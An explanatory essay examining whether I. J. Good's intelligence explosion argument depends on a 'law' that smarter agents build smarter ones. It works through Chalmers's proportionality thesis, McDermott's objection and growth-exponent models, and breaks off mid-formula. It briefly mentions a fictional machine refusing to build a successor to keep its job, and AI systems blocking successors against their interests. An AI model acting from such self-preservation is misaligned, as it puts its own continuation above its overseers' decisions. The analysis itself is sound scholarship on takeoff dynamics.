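# Does the intelligence explosion argument need a law that smarter agents build smarter agents?

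## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and what is the "law of intelligence"?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in several papers around 1960. If people one day design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine could design a better one still. After some number of such rounds, machines would be far more intelligent than people. Good wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

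Some critics reply that this reasoning depends on an assumption nobody has established. The assumption, which they call a "law of intelligence", is that the smarter an agent is, the more easily it can produce an even smarter one. If no such law holds, a machine smarter than its makers might still have trouble producing one smarter than itself.

A common definition of intelligence, given in Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later gave Good's reasoning a formal version, proposes measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, reproduces the passage. By Chalmers's measure, it does not matter whether a machine is conscious or has any inner understanding. The argument depends most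 on a machine's ability to design other machines.

An agent's design capacity is the highest intelligence it can build into another system. An agent can be highly intelligent without having a high design capacity. For nearly all of history, humans were highly intelligent compared with other animals but could not build anything intelligent. The dispute is about how design capacity changes as intelligence increases.

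### Good's argument, step by step

The best-known statement of the argument is a single paragraph in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay based on talks from 1962 and 1963. Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every mathematician at mathematics but wrote poor novels would not meet this definition.

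The definition covers all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass every human designer. Good concludes that it could design "even better machines".

"Better" most naturally means "better than the ultraintelligent machine itself", and there is a reasonable argument that the machine could design something better than itself. If people designed it, then it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it surpasses people at design, so it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. This argument assumes that surpassing people at design means producing better designs, not just equally good ones faster or more cheaply. It also assumes that a better machine is possible. If both assumptions hold, the argument supports one further step of improvement.

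Good then says there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He argues for the first step but only asserts that it would repeat. His definition compares the first machine with humans, so we can't infer from it how good a designer the second machine would be compared with the first, or the third compared with the second. The second machine might be somewhat more intelligent than the first but unable to design anything better than a copy of itself. Machines would then have surpassed people, but the series would end after two machines. Or every machine might build a better one, but with gains that shrink each time, or with each round taking thirty years. Good's premises are compatible with all of these cases.

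Good does cite references for the sentence, and two of them are his own earlier works, a 1951 book review and the 1959 lecture. In the lecture, he asserts the same thing in much the same way. Once a good enough machine exists, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. He adds that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machines and having a great many. The phrase recalls nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. Good gives no equivalent number for machines that design machines.

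Good came closer to giving a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short piece for a collection of scientific speculations. He argues that engineers who managed to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard could probably go on to match a human baby, though at a far higher price. For a small percentage more, they could build the baby Newton, or better. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good uses the word "unquestionably" here too, but for the claim that an explosive development in science would follow, and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever happened in any science before. This claim is weaker than the one he made in 1965, because a large stock of machines at Newton's level might be enough to make it true, even if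 none of them ever improved on its own design.

Good returns to the cost guesses in 1965, in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good grants that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. This claim is about how much more intelligence human engineers could get for extra money. If it is right, nothing special happens at the human level to stop progress, which would help the argument. But we can't infer from it whether a more intelligent designer's next step would be cheaper or more expensive than the last.

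Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it would lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. The modern term "recursive self-improvement" covers both routes, since it means that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves or build their successors.

Later presentations rely heavily on Good's 1965 paragraph. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, opens its explanation by quoting it. Another introduction from the same period, *FAI FAQ draft*, adds a step that Good left out. It says that a machine that surpasses people at designing AI could improve its own intelligence, which would make it even better at improving its intelligence, in a positive feedback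 loop. The repeated improvement depends on this step. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, separates the parts of the argument further, listing the rapid and repeated increase of machines' own intelligence as a claim to judge separately from the claim that it would transform the world.

### The objection

The phrase "law of intelligence" comes from a passage quoted in *We already have good broad theories of intelligence*, a 2011 post on a small blog called Sixty Story Robot. The blogger responds to the passage and attributes it to Stuart Staniford's essay "Taking 'Singularity' Apart". ("Singularity" is a popular name for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.) The essay is hard to trace, and the passage is known from this quotation.

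The attribution to Staniford is plausible but unproven, and the objection's merit doesn't depend on it. It may look odd because Staniford took the idea of a singularity seriously. *Approach to Singularity* (2010), a post on the blog Early Warning, tries to think through the economics and politics of an "approaching singularity" and conjectures that nobody would have a job once it fully arrived. But by a true singularity Staniford meant machines smarter than humans in all important respects, which would cause mass unemployment even if they never designed anything better than themselves. The quoted passage fits this outlook. The blogger also quotes Staniford as thinking it more likely than not that machines will gradually approach human levels of intelligence this century. This suggests that the objection comes from someone who expected machines of roughly human intelligence and took them seriously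 as a social problem, but denied that an acceleration beyond them follows.

The passage combines several objections. According to it, the intelligence explosion argument assumes a "completely unproven" law that "the smarter you are, the easier it is to produce an intelligence even ...". Taken alone, this is a complaint about the burden of proof, and it succeeds against Good's paragraph, which offers no proof of such a law.

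The passage also suggests that the relation might run the other way, so that the smarter an agent is, the harder it becomes to produce something smarter still. A smarter agent may be a better designer, but it also has a higher level to surpass. Suppose an agent with an intelligence of 100 on some scale needs one year to build a system at 110. The new system might be able to build another 110 in six months, which would make it the better designer, and still need three years to reach 120. Staniford's "law" is the claim that more intelligent agents find it easier to surpass themselves, which can be false even if they are better at designing intelligent systems.

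There may also be a fundamental limit on how intelligent any agent can be. Progress would stop at that limit even if the law held for a while and each step were easier than the last. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* records a similar point from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argued by analogy that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress for a time but would not lead to infinitely fast computers, because there are limits to how big and how fast computers can be. It also gives the reply that physical limits on intelligence exist but are very far off. A limit just above the cleverest human would rule out an explosion, while one a million times higher would make no practical difference to the people below it. In 1962 Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, in which case the main hope for explosive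 progress would lie with specially bred men and women, but he called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

The last objection is that the law lacks evidence. Humanity, the only generation of intelligences available for study, had not yet produced anything more intelligent than itself, so the idea amounts to "extrapolating from less than one data point". Even one data point would not be enough, because the law describes a trend, and seeing a trend requires comparing designers at different levels of intelligence. If human engineers built a more intelligent machine tomorrow, that would show that such a step is possible, but not yet that the next one is easier.

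Staniford concludes that the explosion is "utter speculation". The passage gives reasons to think that nobody knows whether an explosion will happen ("We have no clue"), but no evidence that one won't. If that is right, Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified. Any confident forecast that progress will level off is also unjustified, because it needs an opposite law of intelligence, and we lack the observations to support that law too.

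### A law of intelligence and lawful intelligence

The blogger's reply depends on a distinction between two meanings of the word "law". Staniford's law is the specific generalisation that smarter agents find it easier to build smarter ones. The blogger means more broadly that intelligence is lawful, in the sense that regular patterns connect how an entity is made with how well it performs a given mental task. In a simplified case, one could put certain properties of a brain into a set of equations and get back scores for learning, focus or creativity. The idea was already familiar to people who write about AI. An entry that Yudkowsky and Grognor edited on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes lawful intelligence as the notion that intelligence, including creativity, is a manifestation of order rather than chaos.

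Lawfulness in this sense is hard to dispute. If a system's design had no dependable connection to its abilities, engineers could improve AI systems only by luck. Lawfulness also lets researchers investigate Staniford's question, because where there are regularities, there is some fact about how hard each further gain is, and they can try to measure it.

Even if intelligence follows laws, that doesn't settle whether those laws allow an intelligence explosion. The laws of thermodynamics set a maximum efficiency for heat engines, and an engineer who understands them perfectly still can't exceed it. Intelligence could similarly be subject to laws of diminishing returns, which a superintelligent designer would understand better than anyone but still couldn't escape.

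The blogger argues that if there are scientific laws of intelligence, more intelligent beings will be better at applying them, and so better at making intelligence. That is a reasonable inference, but it supports only the modest claim that smarter agents are better designers, and leaves open how much better. *We already have good broad theories of intelligence* says nearly as much, allowing that the degree to which higher intelligence helps in designing still higher intelligence probably varies by domain. The blogger guesses that programming should be much easier to improve in an AI than painting, because coding is very lawful and painting less so. If the benefit does vary by domain, there may be no single law to find, and the answer for the explosion argument would depend on which abilities go into designing AI systems.

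Staniford's remarks therefore raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the argument needs the law. Staniford says the explosion "assumes" it, but this could be mistaken if a weaker premise would be enough. The second is whether the law is true, which Staniford doubts in suggesting that things might go the other way. The third, raised by the remark about data points, is how good the evidence is. This differs from whether the law is true, because a law can hold before anyone has had the chance to observe it.

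## What must the premise say for the argument to be valid?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument in Good's 1965 paragraph is invalid because it lacks a premise about the later machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) adds one and sets out the rest of the reasoning in numbered steps, so that opponents have to say which step they deny.

### The argument in three premises

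Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers's published paper defines these terms and gives reasons for the argument's steps. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define the terms and gave no reason for any step.

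Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. His extension premise is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and his amplification premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Lacking that capacity doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would be almost trivial, because believers could explain away any failure of the explosion.

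Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or soon lead to one.

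One modest improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+. The amplification premise has to cover the rest of the way, from AI+ to AI++, and for this the argument relies on Good's repeated improvement.

### The induction and its substantive claim

Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for its creator, which may be human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). A later system counts as the next member of the series only if the previous member created it and it is more intelligent than that member by at least δ.

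The argument for the amplification premise then has three steps. By definition, if there is AI+, there is an AI₁. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters. If the series continues, some member of it will be superintelligent. The argument uses mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

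Someone could object that even endlessly many steps of δ might never add up to superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, such as 10%, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The argument also needs a scale that fits our ordinary sense of "more intelligent". This matters more once the argument involves growth rates.

The remaining step, from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁, is partly supported by definitions. By definition, each member of the series is more intelligent than its creator, and systems without defeaters use their capacities. The rest of the support comes from Chalmers's claim (c), that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. "Significantly" means by at least δ.

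Suppose people are at 100 on some scale and build a machine at 110, so that δ is 10%. By claim (c), the machine can build something at least 10% better than the best that people can build. The best that people can build is at least 110, since they built the machine. So the machine can build a successor at 121 or more. By the same reasoning, the successor can build a machine at 133 or more, and so on.

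Chalmers bases claim (c) on the proportionality thesis, according to which a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in design capacity. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Staniford had complained that the explosion argument rests on an unproven law, and Chalmers states that law, or something close to it, as a numbered premise.

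### How fast must design capacity rise?

If design capacity doesn't rise with intelligence at all, the series stops after one step. If people with an intelligence of 100 can build a machine of at most 110, the machine's limit is also 110, so it can build its equal but nothing better.

The weak premise is that a more intelligent designer has a greater design capacity, even if only slightly. This is enough to keep the series going forever. People have a design capacity of at least 110. The machine at 110 is more intelligent than people, so its design capacity is above 110. It can therefore build a machine above 110, which can in turn build one more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers's informal summary of Good makes the same step, from the first machine that can build one more intelligent than itself to the next, "by similar reasoning".

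But the weak premise sets no minimum size for the gains, and an endless series of gains can have a small total. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is a better designer than the one before, as the weak premise requires. Yet the gains multiplied together (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ...) approach a limit of about 1.21, so the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process.

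Under proportionality, each gain is at least as large as the last. If intelligence grows by a steady 10% each generation, it passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. The table compares the three cases, with people at 100 and a first machine at 110.

| Generation | Design capacity doesn't rise | Weak premise, gains halve | Proportionality, gains stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
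| 2 | 110 | 115.5 | 121 |
| 3 | 110 | 118.4 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 110 | 121.3 | 259.4 |
| 49 | 110 | 121.4 | 10,672 |

The proportionality thesis can also be stated using the ratio of a system's design capacity to its own intelligence, which is the factor by which it can surpass itself. For people in the example, the ratio is 1.1. The thesis is that this ratio never falls as intelligence rises. Staniford's version of the law was that the smarter an agent is, the easier it is to produce something smarter. If "easier" means that a larger step is possible, this version requires the ratio to rise, whereas Chalmers's argument works even if the ratio stays the same. So the argument doesn't need the law in the form that Staniford attacked, although it still needs far more than the weak premise.

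The ratio can even fall somewhat. Suppose people at 100 can build a machine at 150, and every machine from then on can build one only 10% more intelligent than itself. Proportionality fails at the first step, because a 50% rise in intelligence has brought only a 10% rise in design capacity, from 150 to 165. But the series still passes 10,000 in its 46th generation. The induction requires only that each system can build one more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed percentage. The proportionality thesis guarantees this, but other premises could too.

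If the gains have no floor and keep shrinking towards zero, their total may or may not have a limit. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still have bounded intelligence. In his example, each change is half the size of the last, and the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. That limit assumes a first change of 50%; with a first change of 10%, the limit is about 1.2 times the starting level. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing returns can still add up without limit. The terms of the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without end. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states a general requirement, the "boundlessness condition", which is met if the gains in capability from each round of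 improvement add up to more than any finite number.

Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains don't have to converge, but gains that don't converge can still be too slow for an explosion. Suppose the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 3.3% and the nth 10% divided by n. Capability would then grow without limit. The series starts with the same two gains as Chalmers's converging series and falls off more slowly after that. Yet it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times the starting level, or almost two trillion years at one generation per second. Ord needs unbounded growth because he is asking when capability would become infinite in a finite time. Superintelligence is a finite target, so it doesn't require unbounded growth in principle, and a series that converged on a thousand times human intelligence would still leave people far behind.

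### The bounded premise

Because the proportionality thesis as first stated contains the word "always", it literally covers every possible intelligent system and every level of intelligence up to infinity. Nobody has good grounds for believing anything so general. Chalmers concedes that one might reasonably doubt the thesis, and shows that the argument doesn't need most of it.

One restriction limits the thesis to systems with some property φ, which could be a type of architecture or a way of building AI. The property must meet two conditions. People must be able to produce an AI+ that has it, and every system in the series that has it must be able to produce a better system that also has it. Faithful brain emulation, for example, might meet neither, because an exact copy of a human brain is not an AI+, and making a copy more faithful does not take it beyond the original. The argument needs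 only one type of system that meets both conditions.

Chalmers also allows the thesis to cover only one value of δ and fewer than k generations, where k might be 100. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and at 5% it takes 95. Reaching it in under 100 generations requires a steady gain of at least about 4.8% per generation. The argument does not need the pattern to continue to the thousandth generation.

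The bounded premise restricts the proportionality thesis to one type of system and a limited number of generations. It is enough to make the argument valid, because the induction then has finitely many steps and the last system is superintelligent by the definition chosen at the start. Physical limits on intelligence are then an objection only if they lie below the level that counts as superintelligent. *The Singularity – Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, includes the same restriction in its definition of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI creates a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources".

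"Law of intelligence" is a somewhat misleading name for the argument's bounded premise. A law would be general, but this premise could be true of one kind of AI system over one stretch of its development and false everywhere else, which makes it more like an engineering forecast than a law of nature. It still needs support, and it is demanding because the gains have to hold up across the whole stretch. Diminishing returns that set in at the tenth generation would defeat it, as they would the unrestricted thesis.

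Restricting the premise doesn't establish that the process will be fast either. The induction shows that there will be AI++, but not when. An explosion is by definition rapid, but 49 generations of thirty years each would take almost 1,500 years. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so their steps will take much less time than ours.

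### An explosion without "intelligence"

The argument so far assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared across very different systems. Many people doubt this. At a discussion of Chalmers's work, the philosopher Ned Block raised the possibility that human intelligence is a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode, according to *The Singularity, Again*, a post on the Philosophy of Brains blog.

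Chalmers restates the argument in terms of two specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some form of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then absent defeaters G will explode, and H will explode with it. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, only one of them has to be self-amplifying, as long as some of the others improve along with it.

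The formal version of this argument gives the premise its most exact statement. For any system x, let G(x) be its amount of the capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest amount of G that x is able to build into another system. G′ is design capacity, measured for G instead of for intelligence. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two things are true:

- G′ is greater than G for people, so they can build something that surpasses them.
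- Among the systems that descend from people through a series of ever-higher values of G, any increase in G brings at least the same proportional increase in G′. If one system has 1.2 times as much G as another, it has at least 1.2 times as much G′.

For the proof, suppose people build AI₁, and let δ now be the ratio of its G to theirs, so that a 10% gain makes δ equal to 1.1. By the second condition, AI₁ has at least δ times as much G′ as people. Since people built AI₁, their G′ is at least as high as its G. So AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and each later system can do the same. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level.

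The link between G and H can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, the series still reaches it, but with G growing 10% per generation it takes 73 generations instead of 49. H may not even have to rise in the systems that do the designing. Chalmers mentions happiness, which probably has little to do with skill at design. Skill at design might still go along with the ability to create happy systems, and that would be enough for happiness to explode in some of the systems' offshoots.

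In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a largely sympathetic commentary, Hutter (2012) says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the need for a definition of intelligence in this way, but complains that the result doesn't tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like. Avoiding the definition also doesn't weaken the premise. Proportionality is now a claim about G instead of intelligence, and someone who doubts that better programmers can build proportionately better programmers has the same objection as before.

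But the restatement does help with an objection that Walsh considers among the strongest. He argues that believers in an explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. In 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition did nothing to improve deep learning, which advanced only through human effort. Ten years later the example is dated, since Ord can list AI systems that have helped to find faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and to write the code of new AI systems. The distinction is still sound, and in Chalmers's terms, speech recognition was never a plausible candidate for G. The objection works against anyone who assumes that all intelligent behaviour is self-amplifying, but to refute the G and H version, Walsh would have to show that no capacity is self-amplifying, including the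 capacity to do AI research.

It also follows that a system far below the human level overall could start the process if it had enough G, although Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious that such systems will exist.

### What could stop it

Chalmers sums up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation", and each can fail. Structural obstacles are reasons why there might be no interesting self-amplifying capacity. Correlation obstacles are reasons why increasing a self-amplifying capacity might not increase the capacities that matter to us. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which stop systems from using capacities they have. Only the structural obstacles bear on whether the premise about design capacity is true.

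Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come near the limit recently. Or higher levels might exist, but people might be unable to build a system that reaches them. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff, and replies that the arguments for the equivalence and extension premises already give some reason to think people can build one.

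*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) describes a more radical obstacle of this kind. It measures the intelligence of idealised agents with ordinals, which are numbers that extend counting beyond the infinite. According to the paper, an agent that designs another presumably knows the new agent's code and knows that the new agent's mathematical beliefs are true. On this measure, an agent with that knowledge must be more intelligent than its creation, so not even one step upwards is possible. Even a series of ever-less-intelligent machines would have to end, because no sequence of ordinals can descend forever. The paper's argument doesn't entirely rule out an explosion if designers collaborate, as the paper acknowledges. It also relies on a strong assumption about what designers know. A company that trains an AI system has all of its code but no guarantee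 that the system's mathematical beliefs are true. Still, the result shows that proportionality is false under some precise definitions of intelligence, so the premise isn't simply part of what "intelligence" means.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, and illustrates them with the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. He replies that 10% increases in intelligence-related capacities are more likely to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. His only evidence for this is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. Chalmers also considers that designers might reach a local maximum, a point from which every small change makes a system worse even though much better systems exist. He answers that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes dead ends less likely, and that a designer who sees a promising region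 some distance away can leap to it instead of climbing there by small steps. This is a good reply to the worry about dead ends, but it doesn't show that leaps will stay as easy to find, which the proportionality thesis requires.

Chalmers thinks it is an open question how closely various cognitive capacities correlate, especially in artificial systems. We might expect a self-amplifying capacity to bring skill at calculation but not wisdom. He suspects that enough of the capacities we care about will correlate with it to make any explosion interesting.

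Manifestation obstacles include disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because something like energy becomes scarce, but he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. The other defeaters are motivational. People might choose not to build AI+, or might prevent others from doing so, and AI+ systems might see that creating successors is against their interests, like the machine in Good's story that feared for its job. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ that greatly values creating better ones would be enough for an explosion if it came first, but otherwise other AI+ systems might block it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacles, and Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely one, though "not very" likely.

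### McDermott's objection

In a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that the induction fails because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that McDermott has overlooked the definitions, which stipulate that each AIₙ₊₁ is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ, and that δ is the same for every n. A series of increases of a fixed minimum size can't approach a limit. Chalmers adds that one can still question the premise that each AIₙ will be followed by an AIₙ₊₁, but that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to doubt it.

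This correctly defends the argument's validity, but defining an AI₂ doesn't establish that one will ever exist. Suppose that δ is 10% and that the first machine, AI₁, can build a machine only 5% more intelligent than itself. The new machine is more intelligent than its creator, but it isn't an AI₂ in Chalmers's sense. The series ends at AI₁, even if machines go on improving forever by ever-smaller amounts. McDermott's shrinking steps therefore describe a world in which a premise is false, and don't show that the conclusion fails to follow from the premises. Whether our world is like that is an empirical question that the exchange leaves open, because McDermott showed only that the gains might shrink and Chalmers only that the argument assumes they don't.

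McDermott also objected that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need such a method. He says a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods after that. This is a fair correction, but the argument still needs the new methods to keep yielding gains of at least δ. Chalmers expects them to because the systems are more intelligent, so he is again relying on the proportionality thesis.

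In his reply, Chalmers says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and he calls it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the thesis. By his count, the contributors of the 26 pieces included seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom engaged with his arguments in detail. However, Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the symposium, reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. McDermott also attacked the thesis in substance with his shrinking steps, though he presented them as a flaw in the argument's logic.

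Chalmers parodies Good's argument by applying it to teaching, after a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion remarked that what goes for designing artificial systems may also go for teaching people. He defines a superteacher as a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since training teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording is almost the same as Good's, but few people would accept the conclusion. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts that proportionality holds for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns anyway. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that designing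 AI is different because the result isn't limited by the capacity of a human brain. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how AI development works and can't be established by rewording Good's argument.

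## How strong must the feedback be to produce an explosion?

Chalmers's induction goes from one generation of AI to the next without specifying how long each generation takes. Growth models include time by replacing the premise about design capacity with an equation for the speed of progress at each level of capability. The dispute over the premise then becomes one about the numbers in that equation.

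### From recalcitrance to the growth exponent

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple equation in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. Once a system works on its own design, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and whether an explosion follows depends on how recalcitrance changes.

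Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers two cases. In both, optimization power has a fixed part, which people supply, and a part proportional to the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance could rise in step with intelligence, for example if the system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for each later one. At high levels of intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty would then cancel out, and intelligence would go up by about the same amount every year. Benthall concludes that this would not be an explosion.

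Benthall expects high recalcitrance based on an analysis of prediction, an ability that many intelligent tasks depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limits of its hardware. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get new data. But these limits apply to a program that changes only its own code, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. Benthall accepts that if a system could also acquire chips and run experiments, the difficulty of improving itself would depend on its surroundings.

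Many later models are versions of a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the capability or efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the growth exponent, p, determines how much the speed changes as A rises. Bostrom's formula fits this equation. If optimization power is proportional to A and recalcitrance is constant, p is 1. If recalcitrance is instead proportional to the square root of A, p is 0.5, and if it is inversely proportional to the square root of A, p is 1.5.

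The table shows these three cases, starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With p at 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. With p at 0.5, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate has halved by the time A reaches 4. With p at 1.5, the percentage rate climbs, and A passes every finite level before the two-year mark, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity like this to become infinite. The usual claim is that the curve could fit well over a large range of capabilities before other factors dominate.

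The exponent also makes Staniford's "law" more exact. The time needed for the next 10% rise is proportional to A^(1−p). At A = 100, that rise takes ten times as long as it did at the start if p is 0.5, the same time if p is 1, and a tenth of the time if p is 1.5. If "easier" means "faster", Staniford's law is the claim that p is above 1. Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires only that percentage gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. If all generations take equally long, this means p is at least 1.

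An explosion requires p to be above 1 if it means growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. If it means getting to superintelligence quickly, k matters as well. With k at 1, a hundredfold rise in A takes 18 years if p is 0.5, 4.6 years if p is 1, and 1.8 years if p is 1.5. With k at 10, it takes 1.8 years even if p is 0.5. A p slightly above 1 doesn't mean that anything dramatic is close. If p is 1.1 and k is 1, the singularity is ten years away, and after two years A is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for ordinary exponential growth.

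The equation builds in unlimited growth, because A eventually passes every level whatever the value of p, even if p is negative. The model therefore can't produce Chalmers's series of gains that halve each time, whose total improvement never exceeds 21%. As Ord points out, the unlimited growth comes from using a simple power of A, and more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes one way that progress could fizzle out, presenting it as a position in the debate rather than his own view. If linear gains in performance take exponentially more computing work, then an AI that does w units of work gets back only the logarithm of w. Reinvesting that return adds almost nothing to the next one. If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908. If the AI adds this to its original 1,000 units, the next return is 6.915, and the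 one after that is less than 0.00001 higher.

### What the exponent is made of

Economists had already built a model of research that separates p into parts. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for their productivity, unrelated to Chalmers's δ.

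The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same team will improve it at half the previous percentage rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

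With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed steady exponential progress to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

Automation changes this because better AI means more AI labour. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

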